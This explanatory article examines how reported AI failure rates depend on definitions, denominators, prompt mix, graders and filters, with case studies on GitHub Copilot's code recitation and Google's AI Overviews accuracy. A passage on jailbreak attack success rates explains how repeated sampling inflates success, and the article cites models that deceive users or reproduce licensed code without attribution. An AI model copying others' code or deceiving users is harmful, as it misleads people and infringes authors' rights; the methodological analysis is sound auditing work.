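# Auditing the rates of harmful, copied and false outputs that AI developers report

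## What goes into a reported rate

Companies that make generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, publish figures for how often those systems go wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with the model GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's policy on harassment. Other figures cover text that a system copies from its training material, or hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on auditing such systems, notes that researchers and others use these figures to compare systems, to catch a new version that behaves worse, and to decide whether a release goes ahead.

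A reported rate is the number of outputs counted as bad divided by a total, such as the number of responses, conversations, users or attempted attacks. It depends on five choices the developer makes: what counts as a bad output, what to divide by, which prompts (the inputs that people type) to examine, who or what grades the outputs, and whether to test the bare model or the finished product with its filters on. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate should not be treated as a property of the model, because it changes with how testers provoke the model, the scoring rule and the sampling, even when the model stays the same.

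### One invented week

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 responses to 100,000 users in a week. By the developer's own definition, 2,000 of those responses are bad, and they reach 500 users. A hundred of the bad responses are severe. Ten thousand of the week's responses are replies to risky prompts, such as questions about weapons or self-harm, and 1,800 of these replies are bad. If the developer counts everything correctly, it can publish any of the following.

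| Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 severe responses | 1,000,000 responses | 0.01% |
| 2,000 bad responses | 1,000,000 responses | 0.2% |
| 500 users who received a bad response | 100,000 users | 0.5% |
| 1,800 bad responses to risky prompts | 10,000 responses to risky prompts | 18% |

All four figures are true, but the largest (18%) is 1,800 times the smallest (0.01%). A press officer would probably cite the smallest, and a plaintiff's lawyer the largest.

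The rate falls from 0.2% to 0.01% only because the developer has changed the definition and stopped counting 1,900 responses that it still regards as bad. Definitions also change less visibly from one publication to the next. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests because they overlapped, and renamed its "violence" category "gore". The hate score in an older card therefore covers a different category from the merged score in the new one. OpenAI warns readers about this, and adds that its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

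Unlike the per-response figures, the per-user figure of 0.5% depends on how the bad responses are spread across users and on the length of the period. In the example, each affected user received four bad responses. If each of the 2,000 bad responses had gone to a different person, they would have reached 2% of users. Over a month, more people would receive at least one bad response, even if the model's behavior never changed.

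Attack success rates, the share of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave that succeed, also depend on the denominator, because successes can be counted per try or per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of two methods of "jailbreaking", or getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Against the same Llama 2 model, one method scored 89% and the other 31%. But the higher-scoring method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one, while the other, after a long search for the best wording, produced only one response to submit. A request with a 1% chance of success on one try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a smaller Llama 2 model each request 50 times without any jailbreak,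 on a setting that makes its answers vary a lot. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. It is therefore hard to see what the gap between 89% and 31% establishes about the two methods.

### How the mix of prompts moves the rate

Prompts differ enormously in how likely they are to draw a bad response, so the overall rate depends on how many of each type come in. If s₁ is the share of prompts of the first type and r₁ is the rate of bad responses to them, and so on through n types, then the overall rate R is

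R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

In the invented week, 1% of prompts are risky, and 18% of the responses to them are bad. Those 1,800 responses make up 90% of all the bad ones. The other 990,000 responses include the remaining 200, a rate of about 0.02%. The formula gives 0.01 × 18% + 0.99 × 0.02%, which is about 0.18% plus 0.02%, or 0.2% as before.

If the risky share doubles to 2% the following week, perhaps because of something in the news, and the model doesn't change, the overall rate rises to 0.36% plus 0.02%, or 0.38%. That is nearly double the previous week's rate.

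The overall rate can also rise when the model improves. Suppose that in the second week the developer releases a model that fails on 12% of risky prompts instead of 18% and does equally well on everything else. The overall rate is then 0.24% plus 0.02%, or 0.26%, up from 0.2%. Now suppose the developer keeps the old model, but many new users arrive wanting recipes and help with spreadsheets, and the risky share drops to 0.5%. The rate falls to about 0.11%, and the developer can announce that it has almost halved its rate of bad outputs, even though it has done no safety work. Readers could tell these cases apart if the developer published the shares and the separate rates along with the total.

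Similar drift shows up in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, followed 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations across several releases of the GPT-5 series. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than when a new model replaced the old. The mix of prompts may not fully explain this, because OpenAI was also adjusting the model's standing instructions during those weeks. Still, anyone who compares one week of an old model with one week of a new one should expect differences that have little to do with the models.

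### Real traffic, fixed tests and attacks

Developers take their prompts from three main sources. Production traffic is real use of a deployed system. A fixed test set is a list of prompts that the developer gives to each model. People or programs write adversarial prompts to make the model fail.

Measuring how often users actually meet a given kind of output requires production traffic, or something very like it. Williams and colleagues give two figures for graphic violence from GPT-5.4. In production it appeared in 13.7 of every 100,000 turns. On OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set built from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, the same model failed 16.9% of the time, more than 1,200 times the production rate. The two figures are consistent because OpenAI picked the test prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI states in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error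 rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

Samples of production traffic have gaps, though. The ChatGPT sample that Williams and colleagues used came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, requests sent to the model by other companies' software, and any conversation with a file attached. The remaining conversations are the sampling frame, the set of records from which a sample can come, and the rate applies to that set. People who choose Temporary Chats may ask about different things from people who don't, and nobody can check that from the sample.

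Very rare failures are also difficult to measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a forecasting method that replays past conversations with a new model. In the company's experiments, the method's limit was about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. If a failure is rarer than that, finding no cases is weak evidence that it never happens.

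A fixed test set has a narrower purpose, which is to show whether a new model handles the same known hard cases better than the last one did. The prompts stay the same, so a shift in their mix can't distort the comparison, but progress on them may not carry over to real use. GPT-5.4 failed none of the Challenging Prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, yet in production 11.4 turns in 100,000 fell into that category. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the production rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of them, about as often as chance would. Replaying ordinary past conversations with the new model predicted it correctly in 12. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and across all 20 categories replaying conversations did no better overall than assuming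 that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Even so, it seems clear that hard prompts are a weak guide to how often failures occur in real use.

Test sets can also contain prompts that do not belong there. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten prompts that one widely cited study had classified as political activity forbidden by OpenAI's rules. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline, and answering the other two would be plainly fine. A model that helpfully answered all ten would have a failure rate of 100% in that category.

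Adversarial prompts test whether a determined person can get the bad output, and how much effort it takes. These results also depend on the counting rule. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lets automated attackers probe the model over many turns and adjust to its answers, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed. The resulting percentage has almost no bearing on what an ordinary user will see. A tiny rate in ordinary traffic is also little reassurance about attackers, who choose their prompts because they work. The everyday rate may matter most for hateful language, but one harmful answer could be enough when someone wants help with a biological weapon.

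### Who does the grading

There are often too many responses for people to read, so the grader, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as bad, is very often another language model working from written instructions. Fogliato and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader changes the result. They had a simulated user hold 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, designed to elicit deception, and gave the same transcripts to three graders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80% of them, GPT-5.5 itself passed 82%, and xAI's Grok 4.3 passed 95%. These correspond to failure rates, which developers tend to use when reporting harm, of 20%, 18% and 5%. When the researchers repeated the conversations with everything held fixed, the pass rate ranged only from 82% to 87%, so chance does not explain the gap between graders.

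Opus and GPT-5.5 produced nearly the same rate but flagged largely different transcripts. Of the 36 transcripts that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. Opus was more likely to flag small concessions that the model made when the user pressed it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to flag plain factual errors. The choice of grader also changed the rankings. When the team ran three models through the same test, GPT-5.5 came first when it was the grader, Opus 4.7 came first when it was the grader, and GPT-5.5 came last when Grok was the grader.

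Even the wording of a grader's instructions can change the reported rate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices? (2026)* reports an experiment that gave a single grader, Anthropic's Sonnet, twelve different wordings of its instructions. The harmful-response rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six models in the experiment, much of the variation came from rephrasing that left the structure and framing of the instructions unchanged.

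Failures are fairly common in these experiments' test conversations. When failures are rare, a grader's mistakes can distort the measured rate even more. In the invented week, a grader that wrongly flagged one good response in a thousand would add about 1,000 false cases to the 2,000 real ones.

### The bare model or the product

A commercial chatbot is a model with other software around it, including filters that can block a response before the user sees it. OpenAI runs its Challenging Prompts on the model without those system-level safeguards to learn how the model itself behaves. Users of the finished product may therefore see fewer bad outputs than one would expect from the score.

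A developer could also report only the bad responses that reach users. Suppose that the 2,000 bad responses in the invented week all reached users, and that a filter caught another 6,000 and replaced them with refusals. The product's rate is then 0.2%, and the model's rate without the filter is 0.8%. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that results before and after safeguards describe different objects, and that a reader who sees only the later result may credit the model with safety that comes from the system around it. The difference matters to anyone who might use the model without that filter.

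### Where these figures appear

Developers publish most rates of this kind in a system card, also called a model card, a document on a model's tests, safeguards and known risks that is usually released with the model. The developer makes all five choices and writes up the outcome.

Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. Both developers' staff and outsiders write reports on it. Some of these reports include an attack success rate, but many don't include a rate or need one. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red-teamers often want an existence proof, a concrete example showing that the system can produce some undesirable output. One good example is enough for that, but it doesn't show how often the system produces such output.

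Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an outside audit as one in which a third party rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to be free to set their own metrics and criteria. If auditors may only confirm the approach the company has already selected, their findings depend on the company's choices.

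### Three kinds of check

Checking a reported number can mean three different things, two of which scientists already distinguish. The US National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies of the same question. Each study in a replication obtains its own data, according to the definition quoted by the Computing Community Consortium (2019).

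*Repeating the calculation* corresponds to reproducibility. For the invented week, a checker would take the developer's million labeled responses, count the 2,000 marked bad, and divide. This simple check catches real errors. Williams and colleagues found while analyzing their results that they had entered the rate at which GPT-5.2 fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. The error had made their own forecasting method look better, and they corrected it. A repeated calculation cannot catch a bad label, because the checker starts from the developer's labels.

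*Measuring again on the same definition* means drawing fresh responses and having someone grade them under the developer's own rules. It can expose a skewed sample or a grader that misapplies the definition, but it takes more access, and rarer outputs require larger samples. Outsiders who lack the developer's traffic can try public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates missed the true production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. Estimates this rough are still good enough to question a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten. A mismatch does not prove the developer wrong, since a second measurement from a different month will reflect a different mix of prompts.

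Someone *challenging the definition* behind the 0.01% figure might accept every label and sum but object that the 1,900 bad responses outside the "severe" category also harm people. Recounting can't settle that objection. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish measurement error, where the estimate differs from the quantity the developer defined, from a conceptual gap, where the developer defined the wrong quantity. Their example is a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Graders would all agree and repeated tests would give the same rate, but that rate would be worthless as a measure of safety. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about fairness scores. If they rest on a distorted proxy for the injustice at issue, they can have low validity however often someone recalculates them.

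The three checks require different things from the developer. Repeating the calculation needs the developer's records, and measuring again needs its traffic or a decent substitute. Challenging the definition requires only that the developer publish it.

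## GitHub Copilot and copied code

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, and the OpenAI model behind the early Copilot was trained on billions of lines of public code. Open-source code usually comes with a license that lets others reuse it on conditions, often including that any copy carry the author's name and copyright notice. A programmer who accepts a copied suggestion without the notice may break the license without knowing it. Reproducing training text word for word, or nearly so, is called regurgitation, and news publishers accuse ChatGPT of it too.

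*GitHub Copilot research recitation* (GitHub, 2021), published in mid-2021, measured how often Copilot copies code. The version it examined is long out of date, but the study is still useful because its author set out each step from nearly half a million suggestions to a final count of 41 cases of copying.

### From 453,780 suggestions to 41

Nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work during its early development. The author collected all 453,780 suggestions that Copilot had made to them in Python up to May 7, 2021. These were spread over 396 "user-weeks", each a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python code.

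A program then searched for runs of "words" that appeared in both the suggestions and the training code. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, but spaces and line breaks didn't. The program kept a suggestion only if the shared run was at least 60 words long, or about six average lines. Code the user had already typed could count toward the 60, since Copilot might have helped write that too. The filter left 473 suggestions.

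The author sorted the 473 cases by hand, with help from some developers. Of these, 288 were near-repeats of other cases. Copilot might, for example, offer a passage and then offer much the same passage again after the programmer typed a comment. Of the remaining 185, the author set aside 144 that were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, or code that almost anyone would write for the task, such as the usual way to read a list from a Wikipedia page. The author called the other 41 "recitations".

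| What counts as copying | Cases | Share of suggestions | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every overlap of 60 words or more | 473 | 0.10% | 1.2 per user-week |
| The same, without repeats | 185 | 0.04% | one every 2 user-weeks |
| Recitations only | 41 | 0.009% | one every 10 user-weeks |

GitHub reported the recitations as one event every 10 user-weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks. The percentages are calculated from the same counts. The figure in the top row is more than eleven times the figure in the bottom row, and every case excluded between them was a real overlap with training code.

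At a rate of one recitation in ten weeks, someone who used Copilot on Python every week would meet only about five a year, or between four and seven using the ends of the interval, among some 60,000 suggestions. A million weekly users with the same habits would receive about 100,000 recitations a week, and more than five million a year. In August 2023, GitHub (2023) announced that Copilot had attracted more than a million developers, though not all of them will have used it weekly or for Python. The rate per user is useful to a customer who wonders whether to worry, but a programmer whose code is in the training set has more reason to care about the total.

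### The choices behind the 41

The confidence interval covers only chance variation in the number of events, not the possibility that someone else would have defined an event differently.

Leaving repeats out of the count of 41 recitations makes sense for a rate of events per week, because a programmer who sees the same passage twice has met one case of copying. It makes less sense for the percentage, because the 453,780 suggestions apparently still include repeats. The author estimated that roughly 17% of the 473 cases the filter found would be recitations, or about 80. That count appears to include repeats, because 41 is only 9% of 473. If so, the share of suggestions with repeats included in both counts is about 0.018%, twice the figure in the table.

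The 60-word threshold is harder to judge. The author thought that shorter overlaps would rarely be very interesting, and noted that most of the interesting cases were well above the threshold. This is decent evidence that a 55-word threshold would have given a similar result. It is weaker evidence about a 20-word threshold, because a short piece of code can still be distinctive. The filter also requires the words to match in order, so it could miss a copy with renamed variables.

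Excluding "standard" code seems mostly right if the question is whether Copilot has memorized passages, because programmers working independently will write some things the same way. But deciding what counts as standard takes judgment. The labelers were unsure about 34 cases, which is less than a tenth of the material but nearly as many as the final 41. The 41 also include at least one harmless case that seems unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Copilot suggested the GNU General Public License, a standard license text that appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data, as the start of an empty file.

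As in that example, Copilot mostly recited code when a file was nearly empty and gave it little context. So the rate of recitation depends heavily on how often people start new files. Professional developers spend most of their time in existing files, while students and hobbyists probably start new ones more often. One suggestion that the author showed came almost directly from coursework for a robotics class. Copilot also mostly recited popular code. All 41 passages appeared in at least ten different public files, and 35 of them appeared in more than a hundred.

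The employees in the trial may therefore have seen less copying than beginners would have. They may also have seen less per week than full-time Python programmers, because the study counted anyone who wrote some Python in a week as a user for that week. However, GitHub changed Copilot after the experiment to require a minimum amount of content in the file, so the newer version would not have shown some of the 41 suggestions.

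To its credit, GitHub then released the labeled matches. For each one it gave the copied text, the number of times that text appeared in the training code, and a link to a public example. The author invited readers who disagreed with the categories to sort the cases again, and a reader who thinks standard code should count can arrive at 185 from the released data. For privacy reasons, the release leaves out the rest of each suggestion and the code the user had typed. It also contains no matches shorter than 60 words, so outsiders can't check what the filter missed.

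### The later figure of 1%

By December 2022, GitHub was reporting a much larger number on Copilot's product page, *Your AI pair programmer*. Citing its "latest internal research", the company said that about 1% of suggestions may contain a snippet longer than about 150 characters that matches the training set.

GitHub had changed the measure, so this figure does not show a tenfold rise from the 0.10% of suggestions that passed the filter in 2021, or a rise of more than a hundredfold from the 41 recitations.

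The 2021 filter looked for overlaps of at least 60 words, and the later one for overlaps of at least 150 characters. If a line of Python has 40 characters, 150 characters is about four lines, while 60 words is about six. Short overlaps are more common than long ones, so the lower threshold would raise the rate even if Copilot behaved as before. For some code, though, the later threshold is higher. The 2021 study gives the example of a search pattern, a dense string of symbols that comes to exactly 100 "words". Nearly every symbol counts as a word, so the pattern is only about 100 characters long, which is enough for the 2021 filter but too short for the later one.

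The two measurements could differ in many other ways too. The product page leaves out the number of suggestions, the programming languages, the users, the dates, and whether anyone removed repeats or standard code. We can't tell from the two figures whether Copilot has begun to copy more or less.

Users in the trial each received about 1,150 suggestions a week. At that pace, a 1% rate means about eleven matches a week, while the 2021 headline figure was one recitation every ten weeks. Both figures came from GitHub, and a reader's idea of how often Copilot's suggestions match existing code would depend heavily on which one they saw.

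### Doe v. GitHub

In the lawsuit *Doe v. GitHub*, anonymous programmers accused GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI of reproducing their code without the names, copyright notices and license terms that came with it. Lawyers call these details copyright management information. Section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from intentionally removing or altering them when they know, or should know, that this will aid infringement.

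If Copilot copies somebody's code in 1% of suggestions, it is more believable that it will one day copy a particular programmer's code, but the rate doesn't identify whose code it has copied. Judge Jon Tigar's ruling of January 2024, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), depended on this difference. The programmers needed only a "substantial risk" that Copilot would reproduce their code to ask for an order against future copying, and Tigar had already found that they had alleged one. Each of them needed an actual instance of copying to ask for damages. Three had obtained one by feeding Copilot parts of their own code. The other two had none, so Tigar dismissed their requests for damages.

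The companies objected that no real user would plausibly type such prompts. "Maybe so," Tigar replied, but the rules on who may sue for damages don't require the prompts to be realistic. One example was enough, however unusual the prompt. At least at this stage, courts can accept proof that an output can occur, which is what red-teamers look for, without evidence of how often it does.

The programmers did worse on the substance. Tigar agreed with the companies that section 1202(b) applies only when the copy is identical to the original. The programmers' complaint weakened their claim by describing Copilot's output as often verbatim but "even more often" a modification. In one example, the output matched a plaintiff's code apart from what the complaint called "cosmetic" differences in wording, but Tigar found this insufficient.

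Neither of GitHub's figures measures what his rule requires. A suggestion can contain 150 matching characters even if every other line is new, and another can follow someone's program closely from start to finish without ever matching it for 150 characters in a row. The 1% is therefore neither a rate of identical copies nor an upper limit on copying in the looser sense that the programmers had in mind.

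The programmers tried again, but in mid-2024 Tigar dismissed the claim for good, ruling that they still hadn't shown that the tools were likely to produce work identical to theirs, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (2024). The programmers had pointed to Copilot's own filter for matching code as a sign that it could reproduce their work. The Decoder's *Court ruling suggests AI systems may be in the clear* reports that Tigar answered that the filter didn't make an identical copy any more likely in normal use. He also quoted outside research, according to which Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations" and mostly does so when someone supplies a long excerpt close to the training data.

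That fits poorly with GitHub's own study, in which recitation was most common when Copilot had little context. Both may be true, since near-empty files could account for most copying in everyday work, while long excerpts are a good way to extract a passage on purpose. "Rarely" could also describe every figure discussed here, from 0.009% to 1%.

In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Tigar's, upheld the dismissal, but its reasoning centered on the word "remove". Judge Miller (2026) wrote for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that Copilot creates new works that never contained the copyright information, so it doesn't remove anything from an existing copy. The claim failed even though the programmers had alleged that some output was "essentially verbatim". The court did accept that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury.

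The ruling is limited in scope. *Doe v. Github* (CCIA, 2026), an article by a technology trade group that filed a brief on the winning side, acknowledges that similarity can still serve as circumstantial evidence that somebody removed the information. According to *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), the claim that the companies broke the open-source licenses is still before the district court. How often Copilot copies may matter more for that claim. So far the judges have ruled on whether the complaint was adequate, which didn't require them to determine how often Copilot copies.

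### What GitHub reports now

As of mid-2026, GitHub states in its documentation that "less than one percent" of Copilot suggestions match public code. It gave the same estimate when it announced its "code referencing" feature in 2023, according to ITPro's *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers*. GitHub gives no sample size, date or method for the current figure, so outsiders can't redo the analysis case by case, as they could with GitHub's sorting in 2021.

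Code referencing lets users see individual matches, which they could not do in 2021. Copilot compares suggestions and the code around them, in stretches of about 150 characters, with an index of all public code on GitHub. Customers can have Copilot discard matching suggestions or show them with links to the matching files and the names of any licenses it finds. Some Copilot products have no "Block" mode and display references instead, according to GitHub's *Find matching code*.

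The index differs from the training set that GitHub used for its earlier figures. It omits private code and code hosted elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so it can miss recent code and code deleted before the last refresh. In the editor, Copilot gives references only for suggestions the programmer accepts, and it doesn't check suggestions the programmer has altered.

A company could use these logs to estimate its own match rate and open each link to judge whether the match was trivial. But that rate would cover only accepted suggestions, and it may differ from the rate for everything Copilot offers. By GitHub's count, users accepted only about 26% of completions in 2022, and they may well accept familiar, standard code more readily than other code.

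GitHub counts suggestions, a unit that no longer suits everything Copilot does. Copilot now includes a chat assistant and a "cloud agent" that can write code in long sessions. If the agent writes a thousand lines in one session, that could be counted as one suggestion or several hundred. GitHub's documentation describes matches only as infrequent for chat on its website, and it gives no rate for the agent, although the agent's session logs do flag matches.

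## Google's "one in 7 million" for AI Overviews

AI Overviews are machine-written summaries at or near the top of many Google search results, with links to the web pages they draw on. Google launched them for US users in May 2024. Within days people were sharing an overview that suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, and another that answered "How many rocks should I eat?" from a satirical article. Liz Reid, then head of Search, responded in a post on May 30, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. She wrote that many of the shared screenshots were fakes and that Google had made more than a dozen technical changes to deal with the real errors. According to the post, Google had also found that fewer than one in 7 million of the "unique queries" that produced an overview led to a violation of its content policies.

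Nearly two years later, The New York Times published a test in which about one overview in ten gave a wrong answer, roughly 700,000 times Google's rate.

### What Google counted

In its post, Google describes a violation as an overview containing information that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". A wrong date or a misnamed river is usually none of these, so the figure is not the kind of hallucination rate that developers publish in system cards. Overviews could be wrong on one query in ten without affecting it. It's unclear whether even the famous mistakes count. Eating glue is potentially harmful, but Google calls the pizza suggestion "less-than-helpful advice" and doesn't say whether it was one of the violations.

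On accuracy, Google says in the post only that its tests put overviews "on par with" featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from a web page above the other results. It gives no accuracy rate for either, so readers can't tell from the post how reliable they are.

Google counted only the violations it found and did not publish how it looked for them, which queries it sampled, how many overviews it reviewed or how many violations turned up. It would have needed to check a random sample of about 21 million queries, and find no violations, to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 7 million. If the rate were exactly one in 7 million, a sample of that size would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. People can hardly have read that many overviews in the time available, so Google presumably used automated detection, or divided the number of violations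 that came to its attention by the total number of queries. Both methods miss violations. If Google caught one violation in ten, the true rate could have been as high as one in 700,000.

### Unique queries

A count of unique queries includes each query once, however many people type it. Suppose people type 7 million different queries a total of 70 million times, and one of these queries produces a violation. The rate per unique query is one in 7 million. If only one person typed that query, one search in 70 million produced a violation, and Google's way of counting makes overviews look worse than a count of searches would. If the query went viral and 100,000 people typed it, the rate per unique query is still one in 7 million, but one search in 700 produced a violation.

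Both situations probably arose in May 2024. Google wrote that the errors generally came from uncommon queries, and that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Many people presumably asked afterwards. Google also encouraged anyone who saw the fake screenshots to run the searches themselves. The rate per unique query can't show how many people saw a harmful overview.

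The same query can also produce many different overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. When a query produced overviews on two different days, the texts were identical in only 0.06% of cases. If overviews varied nearly as much in 2024, one unique query could have produced thousands of different texts. Google didn't explain whether it had checked one of them or all of them.

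The effect of this choice of denominator depends on what the rate measures. Xu and colleagues ran searches with 32,608 unique queries. Overviews appeared on 13.7% of the searches, or 16.0% when each unique query counted equally. But the same change barely affected the share of claims that contradicted the overview's own sources, which went from 2.66% to 2.63%.

### Queries without an overview

Google's denominator includes only queries that showed an overview. That is sensible for judging the overviews themselves, but it lets Google change the rate by showing them less often. The same post announced new limits on overviews for nonsensical queries and for queries where they had proved less helpful. The next month, the share of queries with an overview fell from 11% to 7%, according to data from the marketing company BrightEdge in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of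 queries, a new low*.

Suppose overviews appear on 11 million of 100 million unique queries, and 11 of them are violations, a rate of one in a million. Google then stops showing overviews on 4 million of those queries. If all 11 violations were among the 4 million, the rate drops to zero. If none were, it rises by 57%, to 11 in 7 million, even though the remaining overviews haven't changed. Withholding a harmful overview protects people, but no one can tell from a change in the rate alone whether Google's summaries have improved or Google has only become more selective about when to show them.

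### The test for The New York Times

In 2026 The New York Times published *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, based on a test it had asked the AI startup Oumi to run. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), human trainers wrote questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, that each had a single indisputable answer. A question stayed in the set only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong.

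Oumi ran the questions through Google in October 2025, when a version of Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that the overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. According to the company's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), a program typed in each question, captured the overview and passed the text to OpenAI's GPT-5, which compared it with the known answer. If no overview appeared, the program waited a minute and tried again, several times if needed. Oumi's rate, like Google's, therefore covers only queries that produced an overview.

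Press reports give the size of the test as 4,326 searches, but Webb bases the 91% on 1,609. Oumi analyzed an overview only if all its citations pointed to specific passages that the program could find. Of these 1,609 overviews, 1,472 had the right answer and 137, or 8.5%, did not, which is nearer one in twelve than one in ten. Chance could account for a point or so in either direction. The other 2,717 questions add more uncertainty, since overviews with traceable citations could easily be more accurate than the rest. Only 158 questions gave usable overviews from both versions of Gemini. On those, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight answers.

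The grader is probably a minor problem here, because checking a short answer against a known one is fairly easy. Wei and colleagues read 300 verdicts from a similar automated grader and disagreed with two. But GPT-5 judged only the answer to the question, so an overview could pass with an error elsewhere in its text. In one case the Times highlighted, Google correctly gave the age at which the baseball player Dick Drago died but got the date of his death wrong.

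Oumi used its own model to check whether the linked pages supported each claim in the overview. Only 39% of the 1,609 overviews gave the right answer and had every claim supported. A critic could therefore report a failure rate of 8.5% or 61% for the same overviews, depending on whether unsupported claims count as failures.

### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own fact-checked version, which has about a quarter of the questions.

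Some of the questions were faulty, but too few to explain most of the result. Wei and colleagues estimated the share at about 3%. If all of these had unfairly counted against Google, correcting for them would lower the error rate from 8.5% to about 5.5%. Webb adds that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on the two sets.

Webb's comparison doesn't answer the other objection, because Google's version consists of the same kind of question. Few people ask Google on what day Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went gold. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that choosing questions a model had already got wrong raises the failure rate. But those models answered without web access, while an overview can look things up, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the SimpleQA answers. Many real searches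 are easier than these questions, but others, such as a vague question about a symptom, have no single page with the right answer. Oumi's test therefore can't show whether the error rate on real searches is lower or higher than 8.5%.

### 57 million wrong answers an hour

Several outlets scaled the result up to all Google searches. The technology site TechSpot put the total at more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour, and a tenth of that is 57 million. The calculation wrongly assumes that every search shows an overview.

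Agarwal and Sen (2026) made the measurement closest in time to Oumi's February run. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, they tracked the searches of about a thousand US volunteers on desktop computers and found Overviews on about 42% of queries, which reduces the 57 million to 24 million. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) and Grossman, Liu and colleagues' *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) give other figures for this share.

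| Source of the share | Searches examined | Share with an overview | Wrong answers an hour, at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the press figure) | All searches | 100% assumed | 57 million |
| Grossman and colleagues | Representative user queries, December 2025 | 51.5% | 29 million |
| Agarwal and Sen | US desktop users, January–February 2026 | 42% | 24 million |
| Pew Research Center | 900 US adults, March 2025 | 18% | 10 million |
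| Xu and colleagues | Trending US searches, March–April 2026 | 13.7% | 8 million |
| Grossman and colleagues | Trending queries | 8.1% | 5 million |

The shares differ so much partly because Google has expanded the feature and partly because the searches differ. Pew Research Center found overviews on 60% of searches that began with a question word, compared with 18% of all searches. Trending searches are often just the names of teams or celebrities, so the bottom two rows don't represent ordinary use well. The 42% is the best of these shares for the purpose, although it comes from American desktops and the 5 trillion searches come from phones and computers worldwide. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a total of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. That total matches an error rate of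 9% with overviews on half of all searches.

Using Oumi's 8.5% instead of a rounded 10% lowers the 24 million to about 20 million. The more serious problem is that all these totals apply an error rate from trivia questions to everything people type into Google. Nobody outside the company knows the right rate to use. Still, with overviews on 42% of searches, the total would drop below a million an hour only if fewer than about 0.4% of overviews were wrong. The Decoder's vaguer phrase, "millions of wrong answers every hour", is therefore much easier to defend than 57 million.

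### Connecting the two rates

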